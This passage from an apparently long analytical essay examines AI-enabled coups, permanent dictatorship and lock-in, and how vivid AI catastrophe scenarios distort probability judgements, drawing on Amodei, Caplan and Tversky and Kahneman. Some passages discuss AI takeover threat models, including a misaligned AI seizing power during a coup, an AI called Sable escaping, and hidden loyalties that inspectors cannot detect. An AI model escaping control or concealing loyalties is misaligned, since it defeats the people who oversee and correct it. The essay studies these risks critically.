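8. The remaining human soldiers stay in their barracks, and the opposition gives up. (Unspecified: why none of them fights, and what other countries do)

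In South Korea, soldiers were reluctant to carry out step 6 of the plan. In this story, nobody has to make a decision at that step, because somebody already made it when writing the specification years earlier, possibly without a coup in mind.

The president doesn't need to replace the whole army, either. Plotters have usually used a small part of the armed forces and relied on everyone else to wait and see who wins. A few thousand machines that are certain to obey might be more useful to a plotter than a division that might not. This makes step 8 less far-fetched than it looks, but it also means that the outcome depends on what the human units expect one another to do, which no specification can determine.

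Only some of the necessary technology exists. Amodei notes that drones are already central to the war in Ukraine but not yet fully autonomous. Step 3 requires AI that can do the work of the officials who leave, and step 7 requires AI that can run much of a country's infrastructure against the wishes of the people who work there. Steps 2, 4 and 5 require only human choices, and a legislature could prevent step 2 with a fairly short law.

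A company's chief executive would start from a worse position. Amodei writes that AI companies mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and that much of what they would need to do would be illegal or at least very suspicious. They could instead influence their users, who in some cases number in the tens or hundreds of millions. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points to the East India Company and the American Gilded Age as cases where companies captured a state or came to act like one. The East India Company ruled much of India with a large army of its own. A modern company would have to build an army without the government noticing, or secretly make the government's army loyal to it.

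All these plots depend on the AI being loyal. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* argues that somebody who attempts such a coup would also make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotter has to trust the AI with the seizure of power, and can't easily use humans to control it at the same time. That seems right, so an attempted dictatorship could end in one of the takeover scenarios. The commenter adds that if the AI did hand power to the person who gave the orders, this would be some evidence that alignment was working.

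### Rulers who already have power

Most of what Amodei fears doesn't begin with a coup. He lists four tools that he thinks favour autocracy:

- **Autonomous weapons.** Millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat other armies and follow every citizen at home.
- **Surveillance.** AI that breaks into computers, reads all electronic communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government.
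- **Propaganda.** AI companions that get to know people over years and shape their opinions.
- **Strategy.** An adviser that decides how best to use the other tools, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck".

Of these tools, surveillance requires the fewest new assumptions. Secret police forces have always been able to collect more than they could read, and AI can do the reading for them. Amodei gives the example of a government that records everything people say in public places. He thinks this would probably be constitutional in the United States, but until now it would have been nearly pointless because nobody could have gone through the recordings. The evidence for the propaganda tool is much weaker. Amodei infers it from people who fall in love with chatbots or develop delusions while using them, and these cases fall far short of "essentially brainwashing" most of a population.

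He ranks the actors he worries about in order of severity. The Chinese Communist Party comes first because it combines strong AI, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI follow, then other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, including, by implication, his own. China's leaders would only have to keep the power they already have, and he suggests that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome there.

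Amodei has a financial interest in democracies using AI for defence, as he recommends, because his company sells it to them. The Decoder pointed out that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, runs in classified networks through partners such as Palantir, whose software US immigration authorities use to track down migrants. It found no fundamental contradiction with the limits Amodei proposes, but warned that his products could strengthen autocracy at home. Amodei concedes a version of this risk when he compares armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs even though it sometimes attacks the body.

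### What the historical record supports

Unlike human extinction, dictatorship has happened many times. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), counted 457 coup attempts, between seven and eight a year, and 227 of them succeeded. More than two thirds of the attempts took place in Africa and the Americas. Coups have continued since 2010, and *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes a resurgence of military coups in the Sahel, the belt of countries south of the Sahara.

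The one-in-two figure is the success rate of attempted coups, and people mostly attempt coups when they expect to win. This is different from the chance that a given country has a coup, which has been very low in rich, long-established democracies. AI could raise both numbers, but a 50% success rate can at most double, while a rare event can become many times more frequent. If AI makes coups a serious danger in these democracies, it will probably be because many more people there think a coup is worth attempting.

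Powell and Thyne also count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. That definition is sensible for their purposes, but it means we can learn little from the record of coups about rule that lasts forever.

Elected leaders can dismantle a democracy without a coup, and this is now very common. Nord and colleagues at the V-Dem Institute classify countries using ratings from thousands of scholars and other experts. They estimate that 74% of the world's population, about six billion people, lived in autocracies at the end of 2025, up from 50% in 2005. They count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. They also find that 44 countries are moving towards autocracy, compared with 12 in 2005. The 44 include seven members of the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The most common tactic is media censorship, which governments in 32 of the 44 have turned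 to.

Our World in Data shows the same trend in numbers of people, with those living in democracies falling from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. It also relies on V-Dem's ratings, so it doesn't independently confirm the trend. India, with 1.4 billion people, accounts for most of the fall, so the size of the fall depends heavily on whether one agrees with the experts that India is no longer a democracy. "Autocracy" here also covers far more than totalitarian rule, including countries that hold multiparty elections the experts judge unfair. The 28% of humanity living in what V-Dem calls closed autocracies, about 2.3 billion people, is a better guide to how many live under the harsher kind.

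Even going by that smaller figure, people have good reason to find dictatorship easy to imagine. They have read about dictatorships in the news, and many have lived in one. A story about an AI-enabled dictatorship describes a common outcome brought about by new means, whereas human extinction has no earlier case for a story to start from.

History has many examples of dictatorship, but none that was worldwide or permanent. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that such a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and political change, and that no totalitarian state "has even come close". A reader who concludes that a permanent world dictatorship is likely because dictatorships are common is using evidence about one outcome to support a belief about a much rarer one.

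### Lock-in: why past regimes ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considered whether totalitarian rule could become permanent. He reasoned that if the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended quickly through luck, later ones might learn to last. In extracts from a draft that he posted on Econlib (2005), he argued that a regime's longevity depends mainly on succession. Stalin's successors relaxed his rule after he died, and Mao's did the same. Neither regime fell to a popular revolt at the height of its terror.

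Caplan thought that rival countries made succession harder to manage. A totalitarian state that completely isolates itself falls behind, so it has to let some of its future leaders learn about the outside world. These future leaders then see that people live better elsewhere, and they lose faith in their own system. He called this the totalitarian dilemma. He concluded that the main technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem, and that the main political danger is movement towards world government, because a regime that governs everyone has no rivals to fall behind.

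He wasn't writing about modern AI, but his argument shows what AI would have to change.

| What has ended or softened totalitarian rule | Example | How AI might remove it | What could still go wrong for the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat by another country | Nazi Germany, 1945 | A decisive military lead | Rivals with comparable AI |
| A successor who believes less | The Soviet Union after Stalin, China after Mao | AI systems that enforce the founder's wishes after he dies | Someone with access changes the instructions |
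| An elite that sees freer countries | The Soviet Union in the 1980s | AI replaces the educated officials and scientists who might lose faith | The ruling family and its friends still look abroad |
| People refuse to obey or to shoot | East Germany, 1989 | Machines do the policing | Breakdowns, sabotage, machines that don't stay loyal |

AI's most novel effect on dictatorship is on succession. Every earlier ruler had to leave the state to another person, who might rule differently. A ruler could leave an AI-run state to software that keeps applying his rules. But software can have faults, and a rule written in 2040 may be a poor guide to a crisis in 2240. Dictatorships can also survive succession without AI. Power in North Korea has passed from father to son twice without the regime loosening its control much.

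In a passage that he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. The chapter also gives a probability of 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one. These figures are consistent only if he thought a single world government had at most a 20% chance, because 20% × 25% is already 5%.

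Caplan's figures are one economist's judgement, as he admits, and he made them well before the present AI systems existed. The 5% also covers a very long period, while Hubinger's 10% covers only the next decade, so the two are not directly comparable. The ratio between Caplan's conditional figures is more useful than the 5%. He thought lasting totalitarianism would be 250 times as likely if independent countries disappeared.

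Suppose a regime has an even chance of surviving any period of 70 years, about as long as the Soviet Union lasted. Its chance of surviving a thousand years is then about 1 in 20,000. To raise that to an even chance, its yearly risk of collapse would have to fall by a factor of 14, from about 1% to about 0.07%. Anyone who predicts lock-in is claiming that AI would reduce the risk by roughly this much or more, and keep it that low. The claim isn't absurd, since the table gives a way for AI to weaken each cause of collapse. But weakening every cause by half would only halve the yearly risk, and the chance of surviving a thousand years would still be below 1%.

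Caplan warned that people who turn to world government to handle global catastrophic risks could easily pave the way for totalitarianism, which he considered the greater threat. A single world authority that controls all advanced AI might prevent a careless company from building Sable, but it would also remove the independent rivals that, on his account, keep tyranny from lasting.

### What might stand in the way

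Rival AI projects are the most obvious obstacle. If several companies and countries have systems of similar strength, nobody has the exclusive access that the plot requires, and a country threatened with conquest may also have nuclear weapons. Amodei answers that AI can help to build better AI, so a small lead could grow until nobody could catch up. He also suspects, but isn't sure, that a sufficiently advanced AI could find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. Both replies depend on a very large gap opening before others react. His better reply is that even if the rivals stay level, each could still repress its own people, as the three superstates do in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Rivalry between countries protects against a world dictator much better than it protects the citizens of any one dictatorship. Caplan's dilemma would then weaken too, because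 officials looking abroad would see only other tyrannies.

Some people hope instead that everyone will have powerful AI, so that citizens can defend themselves with the same tools. But citizens with the same software as the government still wouldn't have the same drones or data centres, and anyone who uses an AI through a company's servers could lose access if the government took over the company. Wide access would also help small groups who might want to release a pathogen. Davidson and his co-authors recommend a middle course, in which AI developers share their strongest systems with several institutions that can check one another. Amodei proposes that anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that action. That could help a defendant in court, but it wouldn't do much for someone the government acts against without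 going to court.

Dependence on supply chains is a more physical constraint. Advanced chips come from a handful of factories, which rely on machines and materials from many countries. Amodei regards chips and the tools for making them as the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, so he wants democracies to deny both to China. This dependence would do little to prevent a coup, which lasts days, because the plotters could use the chips already installed. It matters much more for lock-in, because chips wear out. A dictator who couldn't replace them would slowly lose his AI police force unless he had built the whole supply chain at home. A world government wouldn't have this problem, since it would own all the factories.

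Constitutions forbid coups, soldiers swear oaths to them, and in the United States the Posse Comitatus Act limits the use of the army at home. Such rules have worked because people enforced them. If a president's machines don't follow a court order, the judges have nobody to send to enforce it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei therefore proposes that autonomous weapons should respond to courts and legislatures as well as to commanders, possibly through an "off switch" held by judges or a legal panel. He would also ban their domestic use.

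A well-designed rule of this kind could make coups harder than they are today. Plotters can bribe or frighten a colonel, or he may come to believe that the country needs a strongman. A robot that refused unlawful orders would have none of these weaknesses. But to know that it would refuse, inspectors would have to rule out hidden loyalties, which current methods can't reliably do. A legislature would also have to write the rule into the specification while the army still consists mostly of people.

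## How imagining an event changes its judged probability

Anyone who has read a step-by-step account of Sable's escape or the president's robots has also imagined it happening. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether imagining an event is alone enough to make people think it more likely. In most experiments it was, though the events were far more ordinary than human extinction.

### Elections, arrests and an invented disease

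Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory then rated it as more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did, although they had learned nothing new about either candidate.

In Carroll's second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would get into a major bowl game, one of the matches that the best teams play after the regular season. But imagining a good season had no apparent effect on predictions of the team's record, even though a team gets into a bowl game mostly by winning. Perhaps imagining can raise the estimate for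 a vivid outcome without raising the estimates for the less vivid events that lead to it. A reader of an AI scenario could similarly become more worried about extinction without judging any single step more likely than before.

Earlier researchers had thought that an event came to seem more likely because people explained it, which made them think up causes for it. Carroll asked some students to explain the result as well as imagine it, and their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it.

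Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) had people imagine winning a contest or getting arrested for a crime. In each case, people came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them, as Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues recount in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985). The 1982 researchers also gave some homeowners information about cable television and asked others to imagine enjoying it. On a rating scale, those who imagined it put their likelihood of subscribing at 4.53 on average, against 3.37 for the rest. About 47% of those who imagined it later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the others.

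That is a large effect, but people can decide whether to subscribe. Someone who pictures himself enjoying cable television may want it more, in which case his higher estimate is correct. Imagining a Carter victory or human extinction doesn't make the event more likely in this way.

Sherman and his co-authors tested what happens when people try to imagine something and find it hard. They told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who only read about them did. Trying to imagine the hard symptoms made students think they were less likely to catch it, though how easily symptoms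 can be pictured doesn't affect how contagious a disease is.

This result is relevant to the complaint that Coxon's warning was too vague. A reader who tries and fails to picture how AI could kill everyone may lower her estimate of the risk just because picturing it was difficult.

People may also fail to notice that their answers have changed. In *How Self-Relevant Imagination Affects Memory for Behaviour* (2007), Thomas, Hannula and Loftus had students report how many caffeinated soft drinks they had in a week. Some of the students later spent two sessions imagining that they replaced those drinks with something else. Their average answer fell from 9.0 to 4.9, while that of a control group who imagined giving up cigarettes fell only from 8.5 to 8.0. When asked to recall their original answers, the first group remembered an average of 6.2 instead of 9.0. In a second experiment, students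 who read a scenario about themselves without imagining it remembered their first answers almost perfectly.

These reports were about habits, so the same may not be true of probabilities. But a reader could easily write down how likely she thinks an AI catastrophe is before starting a book about one, and she might be surprised when she compares that with her estimate afterwards.

### Why ease of imagining might matter

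The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People judge how common or likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind. This often works because common things are usually easier to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an event come to mind easily.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel. They asked other students the same question about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. The median answers were 13.4 and 4.7. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, so the second number should have been at least as large, but it is much easier to recall words by their ending than by their sixth letter.

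Newspapers can have a similar effect. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) describes a study in which people judged that accidents caused as many deaths as disease, when disease caused about 16 times as many. A follow-up study found that people's errors closely matched which deaths two newspapers chose to report.

When people have no similar event to remember, they have to imagine one. Kahneman and Tversky (1982) used the term "simulation heuristic" for judging an outcome likely when it is easy to imagine a situation leading to it. In their best-known example, two travellers reach the airport half an hour late for their flights. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Almost everyone thinks the second man is more upset, because they can imagine him catching his plane with only a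 small change to events.

People can recall past dictatorships but no human extinction, so they must rely more on simulation to judge the probability of extinction. Yudkowsky infers from the lack of precedent that people may underestimate the risk. He cites research on people living on flood plains, who seem to treat recent floods as an upper limit on how bad a flood can get. He has a point about real cases, but people also remember fiction, and films about robot uprisings could raise their estimates.

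### Imagining the same event several times

People who follow the AI debate keep encountering the same few catastrophes, and repetition itself seems to have an effect. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) asked 30 students to list familiar people, places and objects, then combined these at random. Students had 12.5 seconds per combination to imagine an encounter that might happen in the next five years, such as meeting a particular friend at a particular baseball ground. Some encounters had to be pleasant, some unpleasant and some neutral. The next day the students imagined half of the encounters four times and the other half once, and rated each one's plausibility from 1 to 5.

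Unpleasant encounters averaged 2.27 after one repetition that day and 2.77 after four, while pleasant ones averaged 2.47 and 2.81. Neutral encounters averaged 2.66 and 2.79, a small difference that could have been due to chance. *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* reports a similar overall difference from a later experiment (2.60 and 2.93).

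After imagining the encounters once, the students rated the emotional ones as less plausible than the neutral ones. This was probably sensible, since the half who were asked expected, on average, 18% of their daily life over the next five years to be unpleasant and 44% to be neutral. Four repetitions removed this difference in plausibility, even though the students had some reason for it.

Students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to find the repeated encounters easier to imagine, more detailed and especially more arousing. Szpunar and Schacter warn that these are only correlations. Still, the students gave higher ratings for detail after repetition even though they had been told not to add any.

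The effect might be larger for AI scenarios, because a story in which everyone dies is more upsetting than an awkward meeting. It might also be smaller, because extinction doesn't fit into anyone's life the way meeting a friend does. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) found that people believe more strongly that an imagined event will happen when it fits what they know about their own lives. Nobody can convert half a point of plausibility into a probability. Szpunar and Schacter asked about plausibility rather than probability because they feared that the students would rate all such specific events as very unlikely.

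### The invasion of Poland

Scenario writers help people imagine an outcome and also add causes for it, so the conjunction rule applies. In July 1982, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, Tversky and Kahneman tested whether professionals followed this rule.

The 115 participants were mostly professional forecasting analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of that same suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher estimate, although its event required an invasion as well as the suspension.

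Tversky and Kahneman ran the same kind of test about a fall in oil consumption, and gave 245 students a version about a flood. The figures are geometric means, which a few very high answers distort less than they would an ordinary average.

| Outcome in 1983 | Who estimated it | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations (cause: invasion of Poland) | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% | 3.4 |
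| US oil consumption falls by 30% (cause: a dramatic rise in oil prices) | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% | 1.6 |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people (cause: a Californian earthquake) | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.4 |

The same pattern appears in how much people would pay for insurance. Yudkowsky describes a study of business students about to travel to Bangkok. One group would pay $17.19 on average for terrorism insurance that covered only the flight home, but another group would pay only $7.44 for insurance that covered the whole trip.

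Tversky and Kahneman think a causal link between two events makes their combination seem more likely. They asked students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, and 58% chose the second. When the second option was instead that the man had had a heart attack and an unrelated man was over 55, the figure fell to 29%. They also found that people thought a suspect more likely to have killed an employee if the statement included a motive, which was to stop the employee talking to the police. They think a motive has this effect when it is fairly likely, explains the act and wouldn't have occurred to people anyway.

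They conclude that scenarios can help people see that an outcome is feasible, but can be very misleading as the main way to estimate probabilities.

The Polish case is arguably not a simple blunder, because each forecaster saw only one of the two statements and so none of them contradicted himself. The contradiction appears only when somebody compares the groups. Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* treats this as a reason for more caution, because in real life there is usually no second version to compare with. He recommends cutting the probability by at least a factor of four when we notice an "and", which is slightly more than the difference in the experiment. But the right reduction depends on the detail. Adding "and the sun rises the next morning" should barely lower a scenario's probability, whereas adding "and the AI does it in 2031" should lower it a great deal.

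The longer statement may also have reminded the forecasters of a possible cause. They had certainly heard about the crisis in Poland, which had been under martial law since December 1981, but someone who saw only the words "suspension of diplomatic relations" might not have thought of it. In that case 0.14% was too low, and mentioning Poland corrected an oversight. Tversky and Kahneman partly accept this explanation. They describe the earthquake as a reminder of how a flood could happen, and they suspect the oil effect was small because a collapse in consumption makes people think of high prices anyway.

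The two averages cannot both be right, but the experiment can't show which is wrong. Neither event happened in 1983, but that was the likely outcome under either estimate. Similarly, someone whose credence rises after reading about Sable may have discovered a route she had overlooked, or she may have given too much credit to a well-made plot. Explaining why she changed her mind doesn't settle whether the scenario gave her a good reason to do so.

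A commenter on *Burdensome Details* suggests that people may have judged how likely the break would be if the Soviet Union did invade, which is a different question. Tversky and Kahneman similarly thought that the high conditional probability pulled the estimate upwards, though they didn't think people consciously misread the question. Readers of a takeover story could easily make the same mistake. If they are convinced that an escaped superintelligence would win, they may become just as confident that one will be built, escape and win.

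### What people mean by "probable"

The missed-cause objection doesn't work when people see both statements together. In the best-known problem of this kind, Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, but 85% chose it. Critics of detailed AI stories, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, have since used the problem.

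In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argue that many of these people were reasoning well about a different question. In everyday language, "probable" can mean plausible, credible or well supported by the evidence. Listeners also assume that a speaker tells them things for a reason. The description of Linda would be irrelevant if only the mathematics mattered, so people look for a meaning of "probable" that makes it relevant.

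To test this, they gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom violated the conjunction rule. They then asked the students to explain "probability" as if to someone who didn't know the word. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 who violated the rule gave no mathematical explanation. The sample is tiny, and people may not know how they understood a word a few minutes earlier. But Tversky and Kahneman themselves first reported that far fewer people make the error when the question is about numbers of cases, which supports the argument.

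Some other results are harder to explain this way. When Tversky and Kahneman offered a hypothetical $10 for betting correctly on Linda, without using the word "probable", 56% of people still chose the more specific bet, which could not be more likely to win than the other. In another test, 125 students could win a real $25 if the sequence they chose came up in a series of dice rolls, and 65% chose a sequence that was necessarily less likely than one of the others. Training helped somewhat. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error in a version of the Linda problem where they rated both statements.

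So Hertwig and Gigerenzer have probably explained some, but not all, of the Linda result. Their criticism is weaker against the forecasting test. The forecasters chose from a scale of percentages that ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more, and professional analysts are unlikely to have thought they were rating how good the story was.

Their work suggests asking in how many of 1,000 futures an AI escapes, and in how many of those it goes on to kill everyone, rather than whether a takeover is "probable". This wording makes it obvious that the second number can't exceed the first. Some statisticians would object that there is only one future and that probability applies only to repeated events, but someone who accepts probabilities for single events should find the wording acceptable.

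### Splitting one outcome into many

The conjunction problems raise probability estimates by adding detail to a single story. Splitting one outcome into several separate routes, as Critch and Tsimerman do with their five classes of omnicide, also raises estimates.

Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, explains why. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true and not B is

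P(A, not B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support. When a description lists its parts, each part brings reasons to mind, so the parts usually have more support in total than the general description has. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people put the share of American deaths due to natural causes at 58% on average. Others gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which makes 73%. They were describing exactly the same deaths.

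Suppose a reader gives "AI causes a catastrophe" a support of 1 and "it does not" a support of 9, so her credence in catastrophe is 10%. An author then describes a pandemic, a war and a takeover, and she gives each a support of 0.6. The total for catastrophe is now 1.8, and her credence rises to about 17%. If a sceptic then describes several ways things could turn out fine, raising the support on that side from 9 to 15, her credence falls back to about 11%. Her credence can change without her learning any new facts, because it depends on which side has gone into more detail.

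Philip Tetlock found something similar with political experts, whose forecasts he collected for almost 20 years and analysed in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In one exercise, which Collins summarises in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, he asked experts about the possible break-up of Canada at around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. Their probabilities for the simple question added up to 1.0, as they should. When he then divided the outcomes into many smaller scenarios, with different combinations of election results, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of bitterness, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average.

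The total was even higher, at 2.09, for the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. They had been the better forecasters in his other tests. It seems that someone who can see merit in many possibilities will also assign each of them a bit too much probability. Making everyone adjust their numbers to add up to one didn't bring the foxes back to their original estimates, and their accuracy dropped to that of the hedgehogs, the experts who explain everything with one big idea.

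People assessing the risks of AI can also go wrong by not splitting up the outcome. Yudkowsky points out that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If there are seven independent dangers with a 10% probability each, the chance that at least one occurs is 52%. He thinks extinction is such a case, because it could happen in many different ways, including some that nobody has foreseen. People may therefore miss some routes if they consider extinction as a whole, but assign too much probability to each route if they consider them separately. Tetlock's work shows that the second error can be large even among experts.

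### Tests with AI risk

Some researchers have measured how people respond to talks, headlines and arguments about AI, though many of these studies measure concern rather than judged probability. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if its development continued unimpeded was 70%. Of the people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

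Soares co-wrote the book, and the audience had chosen to attend. The survey also had no comparison group, such as the audience at a sceptic's talk. People heard arguments as well as a story, so the survey can't show which of them had the effect. The difference between newcomers and experts could arise because imagining has most influence on people who have few other reasons for their estimate, or because the experts had already heard the arguments.

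In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, a set of three online experiments with 10,800 participants, headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat were enough to make people more concerned about catastrophic risks, though they remained much more concerned about immediate harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilised them least of all the themes, while jobs and children mobilised them most. A story could still raise someone's estimate of the probability of extinction without leading them to act on it.

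A YouGov poll more closely resembles the conjunction problems. Before the questions mentioned any causes, 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Larger shares were concerned about several specific causes, including AI. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy. That is a reasonable guess, but worrying more about a named threat isn't necessarily an error, whereas judging it more probable than extinction from any cause would be.

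Arguments may have a much smaller effect on ordinary readers than the Harvard event suggests. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, about 570 people read arguments for AI risk, and their estimates rose by 1.3% on average. This summary was written automatically, so it is weak evidence. When people also read counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimates than raised them. Answers also varied with whether people used a slider, buttons or a text box, so a real change this small would be hard to distinguish from an effect of the questionnaire.

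To isolate the effect of imagining, researchers would have to give one group a vivid scenario and another group the same claims without the story. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts, including a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and a magazine article about AI that did not discuss existential risk. Random assignment is a big improvement on surveying an audience, but the texts also differ in their authors and arguments, so comparing them can't show the effect of vividness alone.

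### What carries over to AI scenarios

Imagining can also make a safe future seem more likely, so these findings don't show that people who worry about AI have imagined too much. People who find it easy to picture next year being much like this one are also running a simulation. Yudkowsky notes that a detailed reassurance can mislead people just as a detailed threat can. Someone might explain that AI will be safe because companies will test their systems, regulators will read the results, and rival AI systems will stop any that escape. The conjunction rule applies to this story too, because it has several steps.

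In these experiments people imagined elections, headaches, arrests and meetings with friends, all of which they had some experience of. Nobody has measured how much imagining an unprecedented event distorts estimates of its probability, and there is no correct figure to compare people's answers with. It would be wrong, for example, to divide Hubinger's 10% by 3.4 because the forecasters' estimates differed by that factor. Their estimates were all below half a per cent, where a small absolute change produces a large ratio, and there is no reason to think Hubinger arrived at his by picturing a single story.

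Imagining an event can sometimes improve judgement. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Sinclair, Hakimi and colleagues (2021) found that people perceived the risks more accurately after an exercise that paired imagined consequences with facts, as described in MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*. The exercise relied on real infection figures, and no such figures exist for most steps in an AI takeover.

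## What a scenario is evidence for

Imagining an event tends to raise people's estimates of its probability, but a scenario can also give them good reasons to change their minds. A story about AI may show that a catastrophe is possible or draw attention to a danger the reader had overlooked. A story can also be well written without doing either.

### From conceivable to possible

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether conceiving of something shows that it is possible. Some famous arguments depend on the answer, such as Descartes' argument that the mind could exist without the body. Philosophers also distinguish several kinds of possibility, which are nested according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007). Something is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, metaphysically possible if the natures of things also allow it, and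 physically possible if the laws of nature do too. A spaceship that travels faster than light is logically possible, but known physics rules it out. A forecast of what AI will do must describe something that is at least physically possible.

Stephen Yablo proposed in 1993 that a person is justified in thinking something possible if she can imagine a world that she takes to make it true. Peter van Inwagen accepts this test but thinks that we cannot pass it for matters far from everyday life. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri quote his example of transparent iron in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*. Van Inwagen says that to imagine transparent iron, we would have to imagine its structure in the kind of detail physicists use when they try to explain superconductivity. It is easy to imagine a scientist holding up something that looks like glass and accepting a Nobel Prize for making transparent iron, but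 that is only imagining a speech.

He still thinks we can know that some things are possible, such as that a table could have stood two feet to the left or that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes. He compares imagination to judging distances by eye, which is fairly reliable only within a certain range.

Many AI scenarios contain both kinds of claim. Picturing a newsreader announcing that an AI has taken over the world is like picturing the Nobel speech, because it leaves out how the takeover worked. The step in which Sable pushes its technology close to the limits of physics also leaves out how that was done. But most readers can judge whether a company might ignore warning signs, because they know of companies that have. A scenario can therefore be convincing about how people would behave while giving almost no evidence of what an AI could do.

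*Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* defends a version of Yablo's test and objects that van Inwagen's argument would also undermine everyday claims about what is possible. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri think the theory behind the argument is flawed, partly because it assumes that possible worlds exist, but they find another way to support his advice about method. Hawke (2011) defends him in *Van Inwagen's modal skepticism*. A forecaster doesn't have to settle this dispute, since Yablo and van Inwagen both require a scenario to be detailed in the relevant places.

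Saying that an AI catastrophe can't be ruled out is a much weaker claim than describing in detail how it could happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes constructing a situation in which something is true from merely being unable to rule it out, which often reflects ignorance. Someone who doesn't know that water contains hydrogen can't rule out water without hydrogen. Similarly, people who know less about AI will be able to rule out fewer AI catastrophes.

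Some conceivable disasters turn out to be physically impossible. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) notes that we now know this could not have happened. He still counts it as a risk at the time, because people have to act on the best estimate available to them. According to the blog post *On AI Doom*, the scientists calculated that it would not happen and mostly stopped worrying. It was reasonable to give the scenario some credence until they did the calculation, but a more vivid description of the sky on fire would not have been a reason to give it more.

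A physically possible event can have almost any probability. Agar and Vilaça (2025) point out in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* that an alien battle fleet, hidden from our sensors, could arrive in 2030 without breaking any known law of logic or physics. The same is true of a fleet that first arrives in 2031, or in any later year. These outcomes exclude one another, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, and most of them must be very unlikely.

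### How much a story should move a credence

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should change a credence. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A credence of 5% is the same as odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

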